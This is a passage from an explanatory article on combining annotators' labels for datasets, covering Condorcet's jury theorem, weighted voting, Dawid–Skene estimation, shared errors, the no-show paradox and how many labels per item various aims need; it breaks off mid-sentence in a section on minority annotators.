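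Agreement statistics can't show whether annotators are competent. A panel at competence 0.3 produces the same mix of unanimous, close and lopsided votes as a panel at 0.7, but with the correct and wrong sides swapped. Frequent disagreement also doesn't mean that the majority is unreliable. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, 20 independent judges at competence 0.9 have a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two dissent in about 61% of cases.

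### How much a lead is worth

Once the votes are in, we can ask how likely the winning label is to be correct. Suppose that both labels were equally likely beforehand and that a comment gets a toxic votes and b acceptable ones. If it is toxic, the probability of these votes is pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ. If it is acceptable, the probability is (1 − p)ᵃpᵇ. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the comment is toxic:

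(p / (1 − p))ᵃ⁻ᵇ.

Only the difference a − b matters, so an 8–6 vote is as strong as a 2–0 vote. In the 8–6 vote, six toxic labels cancel six acceptable ones, leaving two votes for the winning label. At competence 0.7, both votes make the winning label 84.5% likely to be correct.

| Lead in votes | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.7 | Competence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 84.5% | 94.1% |
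| 3 | 77.1% | 92.7% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

A panel of 14 is right 93.8% of the time at competence 0.7, averaged over close votes and clear ones. A project that sends doubtful items to a reviewer should choose them by the winning label's lead in votes, not its percentage. A rule that accepts any label with 60% of the votes accepts both 3–2 and 30–20, but at competence 0.7 the first is 70% likely to be correct and the second 99.98%.

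The calculation also requires the builders to know p. Suppose they think that all the annotators have competence 0.55 or all have 0.85, with equal probability. A 2–0 vote then makes the winning label 82% likely to be correct, but an 8–6 vote only 61%, because such a close split suggests that the annotators are not very good. (It can also mean that the item is hard.)

### Rare labels

If one label is much more common than the other, the builders should multiply the odds from the votes by the starting odds. Suppose that 1% of items are positive and that annotators have competence 0.8. The starting odds that an item is positive are 1 to 99, and each vote by which "positive" leads multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A lead of three gives 64 to 99, so the item is still more likely to be negative. "Positive" becomes the better guess only with a lead of four, which gives 256 to 99, or a 72% chance.

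Three annotators can never produce a lead of four, so the most accurate rule for them is to call every item negative. This is right 99% of the time but finds none of the positive items. Majority rule is right only 89.6% of the time. Among 1,000 items, it finds about nine of the ten positive ones but also marks about 103 negative items as positive. With five annotators, the most accurate rule is to call an item positive only if all five do. Among 1,000 items, this finds three or four of the ten positive ones and almost never marks a negative item as positive.

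Either rule would suit few projects, because a miss usually does much more harm than a false alarm when the goal is to find rare items. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a lead of two votes is enough to call an item positive. If it does 99 times as much, the harm exactly offsets the rarity, and plain majority rule does the least expected harm. The base rate also matters less as panels grow, because ten annotators at competence 0.8 give the correct label an average lead of six votes.

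A rule that requires more votes for "positive" than for "negative" is not label-neutral. When the two labels are equally common, accuracy is no reason to favour either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority rule is then the most reliable rule under Condorcet's premises.

### Annotators with unequal competence

According to Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, majority voting implicitly assumes equal expertise, and studies of real annotation have repeatedly found this assumption to be false. Without it, the first part of the theorem can fail. Suppose that an annotator with competence 0.9 works with two others at 0.6. The majority is right if the expert is right and at least one colleague agrees, or if the expert is wrong and both colleagues are right:

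0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.792.

The project would do better to use only the expert's labels. The two colleagues would improve on the expert only if each had competence above 0.75. At 0.75, each colleague has 3 to 1 odds of being right, and their two votes together match the expert's 9 to 1.

Multiplying odds in this way gives the best rule for any panel of independent annotators whose competences are known. If the expert answers "toxic" and both colleagues answer "acceptable", the odds that the comment is toxic are 9 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 4 to 1, assuming even odds beforehand. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each annotator gets a voting weight of

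w = log(p / (1 − p)).

The builders add the weights on each side, plus the logarithm of the starting odds if one label is more common, and choose the side with the larger total. This always selects the more probable label, so no other rule can be right more often. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived these weights in the 1980s, as did Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman.

| Competence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
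|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.41 |

An annotator who guesses at random gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is probably right.

In the panel of three, the expert's weight of 2.20 exceeds the colleagues' combined 0.81, so the most accurate rule is a dictatorship that always follows the expert and is right 90% of the time. A rule that treats annotators alike is right at most 79.2% of the time. Adding colleagues with an accuracy of 0.6 hardly changes this. It takes six of them, all in agreement, to outweigh the expert, and letting them do so raises accuracy only from 90% to 90.1%. A simple majority of all seven is right 79.3% of the time.

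When annotators differ this much in accuracy, a project has to either weight their votes or accept much less accurate combined labels. Weighting named people gives up anonymity, and weighting people by their labelling records gives up item independence.

The case for equal weights is stronger when the builders don't know which annotators are good. A majority of these three annotators beats a randomly chosen one, who is right 70% of the time on average. If a platform draws the workers for each item at random from a large pool with the same mix of skills, each label has a 0.7 chance of being correct, and Condorcet's theorem applies with that figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes random selection as one way to rescue the claim that larger groups do better. The claim that accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows is less fragile, since it needs only average competence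 to stay above one half by some fixed amount. If competence falls towards one half quickly enough as new people join, the majority's accuracy can also fall to one half.

### Estimating competence without known answers

The optimal weights require competences, which builders could measure directly if they had items with known answers. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for projects that have none. Their model assumes that each item has a correct label and that every annotator has a personal table of error rates. For two labels, the table records how often the annotator recognizes a toxic comment and how often an acceptable one. The method goes round in a loop:

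1. Start with a provisional label for every item, usually the majority label.
2. Treat the provisional labels as correct, and use them to estimate each annotator's error rates and how common each label is.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability of each label for every item, with better annotators counting for more.
4. Estimate the error rates again, counting an item that is 80% likely to be toxic as 0.8 of a toxic item and 0.2 of an acceptable one.
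5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this expectation–maximization. It may seem circular, but the pattern of agreement between annotators contains real information about their competence. Take the expert and the two colleagues again, and suppose that the two labels are equally common and that each annotator is equally good at both. The expert will agree with each colleague on 58% of comments, while the colleagues agree with each other on only 52%. For any two independent annotators i and j,

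2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

The three pairs give 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the figures for the two pairs that include the expert and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64, so p = 0.9 for the expert. Two annotators would give only one equation for two unknowns.

A simplified version of the loop, with one competence per annotator, takes longer to reach the same result. It starts from the majority labels, which match 82% of the expert's answers and 76% of each colleague's, so the expert looks only slightly better than the others. When the expert disagrees with both colleagues, the first estimate gives the expert a 31% chance of being right. That chance rises with each round, passes 50% in the sixth, and eventually settles at 80%, the same 4 to 1 odds as before. The method then follows the expert on every comment.

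The equation has a second solution, p = 0.1. The model fits the data equally well if we reverse every correct label and replace each competence p with 1 − p. Starting from the majority labels normally leads to the solution in which most annotators are better than chance. If most are worse than chance, as with the threats, the method can assign high probability to the wrong labels and give the largest weights to the annotators who make the usual mistake.

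Another problem is having too few labels from each annotator. Paun and colleagues describe a dataset collected through an online game, with four possible labels and 294 annotators. Half of the annotators labelled 13 items or fewer, but a table of error rates for four labels contains 12 separate numbers, so a method that estimates all 12 for each person will mostly fit noise. They recommend considering models that pull each person's estimates towards the group average, especially for people with few labels.

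The model also assumes that all items with the same correct label are equally hard and that annotators' errors are independent. If two annotators share a mistaken habit, the method can overestimate their competence because they agree. Singer and colleagues give each item a difficulty that can vary by label. On 33 crowdsourced datasets, their method consistently found the largest share of the items with the rarest label, and its accuracy averaged over the labels was competitive.

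The very poor Dawid–Skene scores in the earlier comparison of eight rules probably came from a fitting failure, since two other well-known statistical models tested by Purificato and colleagues scored almost as badly on most of the same datasets. A builder can catch such failures by checking a few dozen items by hand whenever a statistical model's labels differ from the majority's on a large share of the dataset.

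### When plain majority is already the most accurate rule

Some projects don't need these corrections. Majority rule is optimal when annotators are equally reliable and their error rate is below the rarer label's share, because a one-vote lead then outweighs the base rate.

Purificato and colleagues also give a condition for majority rule to be optimal when annotators recognize one label better than the other, and it depends on the size of the panel. Suppose annotators recognize 60% of toxic comments and 95% of acceptable ones. A "toxic" vote is strong evidence, because it is 12 times as likely for a toxic comment as for an acceptable one, while an "acceptable" vote is fairly weak evidence. With three annotators, majority rule is optimal if toxic comments make up between about 1.6% and 32% of the data. Above 32%, a single "toxic" vote should be enough to label a comment toxic. With five annotators,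 the range falls to between about 0.3% and 8.5%. If 20% of comments are toxic, majority rule is optimal for three annotators but not for five, for whom two "toxic" votes should be enough.

Annotators who differ in accuracy don't always need different weights. Suppose a strict annotator recognizes 90% of toxic comments and 70% of acceptable ones, while a lenient annotator recognizes 70% of toxic comments and 90% of acceptable ones. If either of them switches from "acceptable" to "toxic", the odds that the comment is toxic go up by the same factor, 21. Only the number of "toxic" votes matters, so an anonymous rule loses no information. Purificato and colleagues work out when majority rule is optimal for two groups whose accuracies are swapped in this way.

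These conditions depend on error rates and label shares that builders usually have to estimate. Purificato and colleagues found that putting estimates into the formula often gave the right answer. They also derived a stricter test that guarantees a correct verdict with high probability, but it often missed cases where majority rule was optimal.

Even the best possible rule for combining labels may do little better than giving every item the more common label. In the ZenCrowd dataset, where 78.3% of items have the same label, that approach would be right 78.3% of the time. Majority rule was right 74.0% of the time, and a benchmark rule that was given the annotators' average error rates reached 78.4%. The annotators were right only 58% of the time on one label and 51% on the other, so their votes added almost no information beyond the base rate.

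### Whether both premises can hold together

Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that the usual defences of competence and independence rely on different meanings of "probability". In annotation, one meaning applies to a particular comment and the other to a comment drawn at random from the dataset.

Independence is plausible for a single comment if we hold fixed everything that could influence more than one annotator, such as the comment's wording, the guideline and the missing context. The remaining influences, such as tiredness or a moment's inattention, are private to each person. But competence on this comment may be below one half. For example, most readers may mislabel a comment that quotes an abusive message in order to condemn it. The builders can often see that a comment looks toxic and predict that nearly everyone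 will label it toxic. From this they can infer only that competence is close to 1 or close to 0, and they would need to know the correct label to tell which.

If a comment is drawn at random, competence above one half is plausible, because annotators are probably right about most comments. But their votes are not independent, even if they never speak to each other, because they read the same comment. For example, if 80% of comments are straightforward, with competence 0.9, and 20% are misleading, with competence 0.1, average competence is 0.74. If the first annotator is right, the comment is probably straightforward, and the second annotator is right 88% of the time. If the first is wrong, the comment is probably misleading, and the second is right only 35% of the time.

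A project could satisfy both premises, but Dietrich argues that its builders can hardly ever know that it does. His objection is convincing for ordinary annotation, where everyone interprets the same text or image.

Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann later answered it with a theorem that has weaker premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. It requires independence only once we hold the common influences fixed. It also lets competence fall below one half on some items, as long as competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Under these premises, larger panels are still more accurate, which is the part of Condorcet's theorem that matters most to a project with a few annotators per item, but accuracy no longer has to approach certainty as the panel grows. In the example, competence is 0.9 on 80% of comments and 0.1 on only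 20%, so the condition on competence holds. Accuracy rises from 74% with one annotator to 78.3% with three and 79.5% with five, but it never exceeds 80%, the share of straightforward comments.

*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) gives a similar result for a model of social influence in which people repeatedly copy random members of their group, some of whom never change their minds. If two stubborn members hold the correct view and one holds the wrong view, each of the others is right two thirds of the time. The majority of a very large group is right 75% of the time, which is better than one person but far from certain.

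Another reply is that judges sometimes each produce new evidence. Several laboratories that each test their own sample from a mole come closer to meeting Condorcet's premises than several dermatologists looking at one photograph. Even then, something unusual about the tissue could make every test give the wrong result.

Sasahara and colleagues point out that if a developer repeatedly samples a fixed language model's answers to a single item, with the same prompt and settings, the answers are independent and each has the same probability of being correct. But that probability may be below one half, in which case taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Independence therefore doesn't establish competence, as Dietrich's argument implies.

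### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, the correct one can win without a majority of the votes. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that the probability of the plurality rule choosing the correct label approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows, if annotators judge independently, with the same probabilities, and are more likely to choose the correct label than any particular wrong one. Suppose they choose the correct label 40% of the time and each of two wrong labels 30% of the time. With ties broken at random, plurality is right 42.4% of the time with three annotators, 44.7% with five and about 82% with 101. If there were only two labels and annotators were still right 40% of the time, larger panels would be less accurate than smaller ones.

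The wrong answers have to be spread out for this to work. If 40% of annotators choose the correct label, "insult", but 45% choose "threat" and 15% choose "spam", a larger panel is more likely to choose "threat". To predict how well plurality will do, builders therefore need to know which labels annotators confuse as well as their average competence. The Dawid–Skene tables record these confusions, so if an annotator often calls insults threats, the method can count that person's "threat" partly as evidence for "insult".

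The result about margins also holds for more than two labels if all annotators have the same competence and spread their errors evenly over the wrong labels. The odds between any two labels then depend on the difference between their vote counts. With three labels and competence 0.7, each wrong label gets 15% of the votes on average, so each extra vote in a label's lead multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.15, or about 4.7. With two labels, the factor is 2.3. Purificato and colleagues show that plurality remains optimal under these assumptions as long as no label is more than 4.7 times as common as another.

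For labels with a natural order, such as "acceptable", "borderline" and "violating", builders can use the median instead. The median is wrong only if at least half of the annotators err in the same direction. Michael Morreau proved in 2021 that the probability of a correct median approaches 1 as annotators are added, if they are independent, have the same error probabilities, and are each less than 50% likely to be too severe and less than 50% likely to be too lenient. For example, if a comment is really borderline, the median is correct when 40% of annotators say so, 35% are too severe and 25% are too lenient. If a comment is really violating, every error is too lenient, so more than half of the annotators have to be right.

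## When more annotators change or worsen the label

Under Condorcet's premises, adding annotators in pairs to an odd-sized panel always makes its majority label more reliable. Real panels can become less accurate as they grow if the new annotators are weaker than the existing ones. Even when all annotators are equally good, this can happen if most people misjudge some items or if the annotators share a mistake. Some aggregation rules can also change the result in a way that goes against the added rankings, however good the annotators are.

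### Items that mislead most annotators

Take 1,000 comments, of which 800 are plain and 200 are sarcastic. Each annotator labels a plain comment correctly 80% of the time and a sarcastic one only 40% of the time, and they all judge independently. The table shows how many majority labels we should expect to be correct:

| Annotators | Plain comments correct (of 800) | Sarcastic comments correct (of 200) | Overall accuracy |
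|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 80 | 72.0% |
| 3 | 717 | 70 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 754 | 63 | 81.7% |
| 11 | 791 | 49 | 84.0% |
| 13 | 794 | 46 | 84.0% |
| 21 | 799 | 35 | 83.4% |
| 101 | 800 | 4 | 80.4% |

Accuracy peaks at 13 annotators, slightly above its level at 11, and then falls towards 80%, the share of plain comments. Adding two annotators can change a label only where the vote was won by one vote, and such close votes become rare much sooner on plain comments than on sarcastic ones. Going from one annotator to three gains eight times as many correct labels on plain comments as it loses on sarcastic ones. This ratio falls by a third with each further pair, and going from 13 annotators to 15 loses more correct labels than it gains.

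Although a panel of 101 annotators is more accurate overall than a single annotator, it mislabels nearly all of the sarcastic comments. The resulting dataset would be useless for testing whether a classifier understands sarcasm.

Even Dietrich and Spiekermann's jury theorem, with its weaker premises, doesn't cover this dataset, because competence is ten points below one half on a fifth of the comments and never exactly ten points above it. The theorem would apply if the sarcastic comments were harder, with competence at 20%. Overall accuracy would then rise steadily, from 68% with one annotator to 79.3% with eleven. A panel of three would already mislabel about 90% of the sarcastic comments, so adding more annotators could lower accuracy on them only slightly.

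According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as the panel grows without limit, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of items on which competence is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. Adding annotators can't raise accuracy above that level, but giving them better information about each item might. For instance, showing them the conversation around a sarcastic comment could raise their competence on it above one half, and a larger panel would then help.

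### Mistakes that annotators share

Annotators may also make the same mistake because they rely on the same cue. If five dermatologists follow a guideline that every mole smaller than six millimetres is benign, they will all miss the same small melanomas. A trainer's misleading example can have this effect, and so can a shared background, for instance if nobody on the panel knows the dialect a comment is written in.

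Let c be the share of items on which all the annotators follow a common cue, and let r be the probability that the cue points to the correct label. On the other items they judge independently, and a majority of n annotators is right with probability P(n). The panel's overall accuracy is then

c × r + (1 − c) × P(n).

If competence on the other items is above one half, P(n) approaches 1 as the panel grows, so accuracy approaches

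c × r + (1 − c) = 1 − c(1 − r).

If annotators follow the cue on 20% of items and it is right on 70% of those, accuracy cannot exceed 94%. The cue is wrong on the other 6% of items, and hiring more people who use the same cue won't correct any of them.

Some annotators will ignore a bad cue. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) uses a standard model in which each annotator copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges independently. The leader doesn't vote and could stand for a trainer or a worked example. When the leader is wrong, an annotator with competence p is right only by judging independently and correctly, which has probability p(1 − π). If that is above one half, the majority of a large enough panel is still right. If it is below one half, a large panel repeats the leader's mistakes, and its accuracy approaches the leader's as the panel grows.

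At competence 0.7, the turning point is at π = 2/7, or about 29%. The table assumes that the leader is also right 70% of the time:

| Annotators | No copying | Each copies 30% of the time | Each copies 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 79.8% | 75.2% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 83.8% | 72.3% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 82.6% | 70.0% |
| no limit | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

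With 50% copying, five annotators do better than 21, and 101 do no better than one. Karge also proves that, when the leader is as competent as the annotators, the correlation between any two annotators' votes is π². The turning point therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, which a project could easily overlook.

Builders can look for shared errors by checking whether annotators agree more often than independent judges would. Sasahara and colleagues recommend a version of this test that compares how often panels split, but only after adjusting for easy items and for differences in accuracy. The adjustment is essential because builders could otherwise mistake differences in difficulty between items for copying. In the dataset with sarcastic comments, no annotator copies another. Two annotators still agree on 64.8% of comments, while independent annotators who were right 72% of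 the time on every comment would agree on only 59.7%.

Whether a common cue produces errors depends on what determines the correct label. If a platform's policy defines it, annotators who follow the policy closely are competent. If a biopsy determines it, following a bad guideline produces errors, and the project needs a better guideline or people trained elsewhere.

Builders can also improve a panel by removing votes. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) models annotators who first answer practice questions with feedback, then vote only if they are confident enough that their competence is above one half. An annotator who starts with no idea of their ability and gets three of five questions right should be about 65% confident of this. They would vote if the project required 50% confidence and abstain if it required 75%. This filter removes people who are generally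 poor at the task. It does much less about errors caused by sarcasm or a bad guideline, because an annotator can pass the practice questions and still be misled by either. The model does not capture such errors, since it gives each annotator one fixed competence for all tasks and assumes that errors are independent.

### When a rule punishes participation

More annotators can also produce a worse result because of the rule. Suppose nine annotators rank three labels for a comment:

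| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | acceptable | borderline | violating |
| 3 | borderline | acceptable | violating |
| 2 | violating | borderline | acceptable |

In a runoff, "violating" has the fewest first choices and drops out. Its two supporters' votes go to "borderline", which beats "acceptable" by 5–4. Then two more annotators join and rank the labels violating, borderline, acceptable. The first choices are now four for "acceptable", three for "borderline" and four for "violating", so "borderline" drops out. Its three supporters prefer "acceptable" to "violating", and "acceptable" wins by 7–4. By joining, the two newcomers changed the comment's label from their second choice to their last.

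Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams discovered this effect in runoff elections and called it the *no-show paradox*. A rule avoids it for individual voters if it satisfies *participation*, which means that nobody can get a worse result by voting than by staying away. Plurality satisfies participation because a new vote adds one to the annotator's first choice and nothing to any other label, so the winner either stays the same or becomes that first choice. The Borda count also satisfies it, because a new annotator gives more points to the labels they rank higher, so no label can overtake one they prefer. In the example, "borderline" leads under the Borda count both before and after the newcomers arrive.

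"Borderline" also beats each of the other labels head to head in both panels, which reflects a general result for labels on a scale. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, discusses rules that always choose the pairwise winner when there is one. Under these rules, no group of annotators can gain by abstaining if the annotators' opinions are single-peaked along the scale.

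Runoffs have no such protection, and Mohsin finds that people at the ends of the scale, like the two newcomers, are especially likely to do better by abstaining. In one simulation, Mohsin places five options at random points on a line and looks for only one version of the paradox, in which the middle option beats its right-hand neighbour in the final. That final occurred in about 5.2% of 100,000 runs. In about 19% of those cases, people at the left end could have got an option they preferred by abstaining. The paradox can also arise in other ways, and it becomes more common as the number of options grows.

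When the options don't lie on a line, choosing the pairwise winner can also conflict with participation. Hervé Moulin proved that with at least four options and 25 voters, no rule that returns a single winner can always choose the pairwise winner when there is one and also satisfy participation. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used a computer search to lower the 25 to 12 and found a rule with both properties for four options and up to 11 voters, so 12 is the exact limit. With four options, familiar rules can violate participation with even fewer voters. Kemeny's rule can do so with four, and the *maximin* rule, which picks the option whose worst pairwise result is least bad, can do so with seven. With three options, maximin satisfies participation for any number of voters, as *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*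 (2024) explains.

Annotators are usually paid to answer, so few will abstain to influence a label. The paradox still matters to the builders. If they treat the rankings as evidence, two more reports that a comment is worse than acceptable are no reason to label it acceptable. If they aim to represent the annotators' judgements, the project has represented these two people less well than if it had not asked them.

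### How often a hundred labels overturn five

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, tested how stable labels from small panels are. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. Most of the items come from the SNLI and MNLI datasets, in which annotators read a short text and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The rest come from αNLI, in which annotators choose the more likely of two explanations for a sequence of events.

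| Source | Items relabelled | Original labels per item | Most common label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514, all with a 3-of-5 majority | 5 | 25.0% |
| MNLI | 1,599, all with a 3-of-5 majority | 5 | 31.8% |
| αNLI | 1,532, the whole development set | 1 | 10.6% |

The rates for SNLI and MNLI are high because Nie and colleagues chose contested items. The changed labels make up only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. Those figures are minimums, since nobody relabelled the items on which four or five of the original annotators had agreed. The αNLI items weren't selected for disagreement, but they show the reliability of one label rather than of a majority of five.

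In one changed item, annotators read about a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones and judged the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said the statement was definitely correct. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose "neither" and seven agreed with the old label. If only 7% of people would give the old answer, a random panel of five would have a majority for it about 0.3% of the time. A few such chance majorities are likely among thousands of items. But the new annotators had to pass a screening test and a training phase, so some of the changes may reflect a different pool of people.

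Adding annotators can change a label without correcting it. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to relabel 500 MNLI items and explain every label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. They found errors of their own on 37.6% of the items. Yet after the researchers removed every label that no annotator who had chosen it still defended, an average of 1.5 different labels per item remained, down from about 1.8. Extra annotators can outvote careless mistakes, but on many of these items more than one label is defensible.

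It is also uncertain how much the extra labels help a model trained on them. In *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process*, Kadasi and Singh (2023) trained five language models on ChaosNLI with between one and 100 labels per item. On the SNLI items, one model, RoBERTa, was 64.7% accurate with one label per item and 75.0% accurate with 100. On αNLI, two smaller models did best with three labels. The drop after that is weak evidence of harm, because the best and worst results for one of them, BERT, differed by 1.5 percentage points, or roughly two items in a test set of about 150. The test labels also came from the same number of annotators as the training labels, so the test changed as the researchers added labels.

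### More labels per item or more items

A project that can afford 3,000 labels could label 3,000 comments once or 1,000 comments three times. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, labelling each item once is better for finding out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. For smaller budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and one label per item was consistently best.

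To see why, suppose one classifier is right 81% of the time and the other 80%, and each label has an 80% chance of being correct. A classifier scores a point when it matches the label.

- With one label per comment, the better classifier has an expected lead of 18 points over 3,000 comments. If the classifiers err independently, chance typically moves the lead by about 31 points either way. The better one comes out ahead about 72% of the time.
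- With three labels per comment, the majority label is right 89.6% of the time, but there are only 1,000 comments. The expected lead is about eight points and chance typically moves it by 18. The better classifier comes out ahead about 67% of the time.

(Both percentages assume a coin toss if the classifiers tie.) More generally, taking a majority of three labels multiplies the expected lead per item by at most 1.5. Labeling three times as many items once each reduces the effect of chance by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so it is always the better option.

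Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that a majority of the whole crowd would give. With two labels and no exact tie in the crowd, a randomly chosen annotator gives the correct label more than half the time on every item. The sarcastic comments wouldn't break this premise, because whatever label most people gave them would count as correct. If the aim is to detect sarcasm that most people miss, the theorem doesn't apply. It can also fail when the label errors favour the worse classifier, for example because that classifier has learned the same misleading cue as the annotators. One label per item may not be the best use of money if new items are expensive, as with scans of patients with a rare disease.

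Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted simulations to five real datasets and simulated two models, one that answers like the human annotators and one with added noise. They then tested which combinations of items and labels per item could reliably tell the two models apart. For every dataset, 1,000 labels in total or fewer were enough on at least one performance measure. These smallest sufficient budgets almost always had more than ten labels per item.

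The two results have different targets. Dorner and Hardt want to know which classifier matches the majority more often. Several of Pandita and colleagues' measures compare the full distribution of answers, and some of these give misleading results with one label per item. Imagine that 60% of people would call each comment in a dataset toxic. Model A predicts 60% toxic and 40% acceptable, which is exactly right, while model B predicts 100% toxic. One of the measures adds up the differences between predicted and observed shares, so a lower score is better:

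| | Model A | Model B | Apparently better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per comment, on average | 0.96 | 0.80 | B |
| Very many labels per comment | 0 | 0.80 | A |

With one label per comment, the observed shares are always 100% and 0%, so the measure rewards model B's false certainty, and adding more comments doesn't help. This is partly a fault of the measure, because model A would win even with one label per comment if the builders scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed label. In Pandita and colleagues' simulations, the models also give as many answers per item as the people do, so increasing that number measures the models more precisely too. More human labels alone wouldn't do that.

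Later work confirms that the best number of labels depends heavily on the measure. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), two measures that compare distributions gave statistically significant results with 1,000 labels in total, accuracy with 5,000, and precision only with 50,000. Even for the same two measures and the same total, changing how the data were resampled reduced the number of labels required per item from 100 to 40.

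*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) finds a similar pattern in training. Kohli trained models on soft labels made from three to 100 of ChaosNLI's labels per item. With about ten labels per item, the models achieved 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the human distributions. They needed about 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people most. A few labels are enough to estimate the share of the most common answer, which largely determines how well two distributions match, but estimating the shares of rarer answers takes many more. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ on other tasks.

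Measuring polarization takes a similar number of annotators. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that estimates of how polarized annotators are improve only marginally beyond 20 annotators per item, and that some uncertainty remains however many a project adds.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how much each additional label on an item improves predictions of annotators' answers. In three datasets, the second additional label improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. When the aim was to cover a whole dataset, spreading a fixed budget evenly across items did better in all 15 comparisons than concentrating it on fewer items, and significantly better in 14.

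| Aim | Labels per item that the studies favour |
|---|---|
| Find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers | 1, on as many items as possible (Dorner and Hardt) |
| Compare how well models reproduce people's range of answers | usually more than 10 (Pandita and colleagues) |
| Train a model to match people's range of answers | about 10 (Kohli) |
| Train a model to recognize which items divide people | about 20 to 50 (Kohli) |
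| Estimate how polarized annotators are | up to 20 (*Are we chasing ghosts?*) |

These numbers don't establish how many labels a single item needs for its majority label to be trustworthy. A platform that removes a particular post can't make up for a doubtful label on that post by labelling others.

### When to stop adding annotators

When each item needs its own dependable label, a project can decide how many annotators to ask as the answers come in. It can stop after a 3–0 vote and ask a fifth annotator only after a 2–2 split. This gives the same majority label as asking all five, and at competence 0.7 it takes an average of only 3.9 annotators per item.

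The project can save more by dropping the fixed panel and stopping as soon as one label leads by three votes. In the dataset with sarcastic comments, this takes an average of 4.8 labels on a plain comment and 8.1 on a sarcastic one, or 5.5 overall. About 83.3% of the final labels are correct, slightly more than with a fixed panel of seven. But only 23% of the sarcastic comments get the correct label, because the wrong one usually reaches a three-vote lead first.

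Builders who watch the votes arrive should look at the winning label's lead rather than its share. Under Condorcet's premises, a comment's label becomes more reliable when the vote goes from 3–0 to 14–6, because the lead grows from 3 votes to 8.

A lead that stays small as the votes accumulate is a real warning. In the dataset with sarcastic comments, if both labels are equally common, a one-vote lead means something different at each panel size:

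| Vote | Probability that the winning label is correct |
|---|---|
| 2–1 | 69% |
| 6–5 | 54% |
| 11–10 | 43% |

On a plain comment, 21 annotators typically split about 17–4. An 11–10 vote is therefore very likely to come from a sarcastic comment, where each vote is more often wrong than right. Even after a 13–8 vote, the winning label has only a 44% chance of being correct. Reversing such labels would be rash, because the builders can't tell from the votes alone that competence on the hard comments is below one half. But they have good reason to stop paying for more votes of the same kind. They could instead send the comment to somebody with more context or expertise, or record the split.

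To check the whole dataset, the builders can collect extra labels on a sample of items with known answers and plot accuracy against panel size. Sasahara and colleagues suggest that the curve may flatten because the annotators have reached the limit of their competence or because their answers are no longer independent. The builders should also plot the curve separately for each kind of item. In the dataset with sarcastic comments, overall accuracy rises until the thirteenth annotator, while accuracy on the sarcastic comments falls from the start.

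When there is no correct answer, extra annotators can't make a label less accurate, and when to stop depends on how precisely the project needs to know what people think. If 60% of a large population would call a comment toxic, the share in a random panel of five typically misses that figure by about 22 percentage points. The typical miss falls to 11 points with 20 people and to five with 100. Halving the error always takes four times as many people. A closely divided item may never produce a dependable winner. For example, one SNLI item asks whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety". The original annotators said yes by three votes to two, and the 100 new ones split 50–50.

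## Whose labels are counted, and whether to merge them

Researchers who want to know what people think also have to decide which people to ask. Anonymity doesn't help them choose, because it only requires a rule to treat everyone on the panel alike. A rule can satisfy it even if the panel consists entirely of the lead researcher's friends.

### A minority of 30%

Suppose 30% of an annotator pool belongs to a community that reads certain comments differently. On those comments, its members always give the opposite label to everybody else. The project draws annotators at random and takes a majority vote, so the community decides a label only when its members fill most of the seats. With five annotators, the chance of that is

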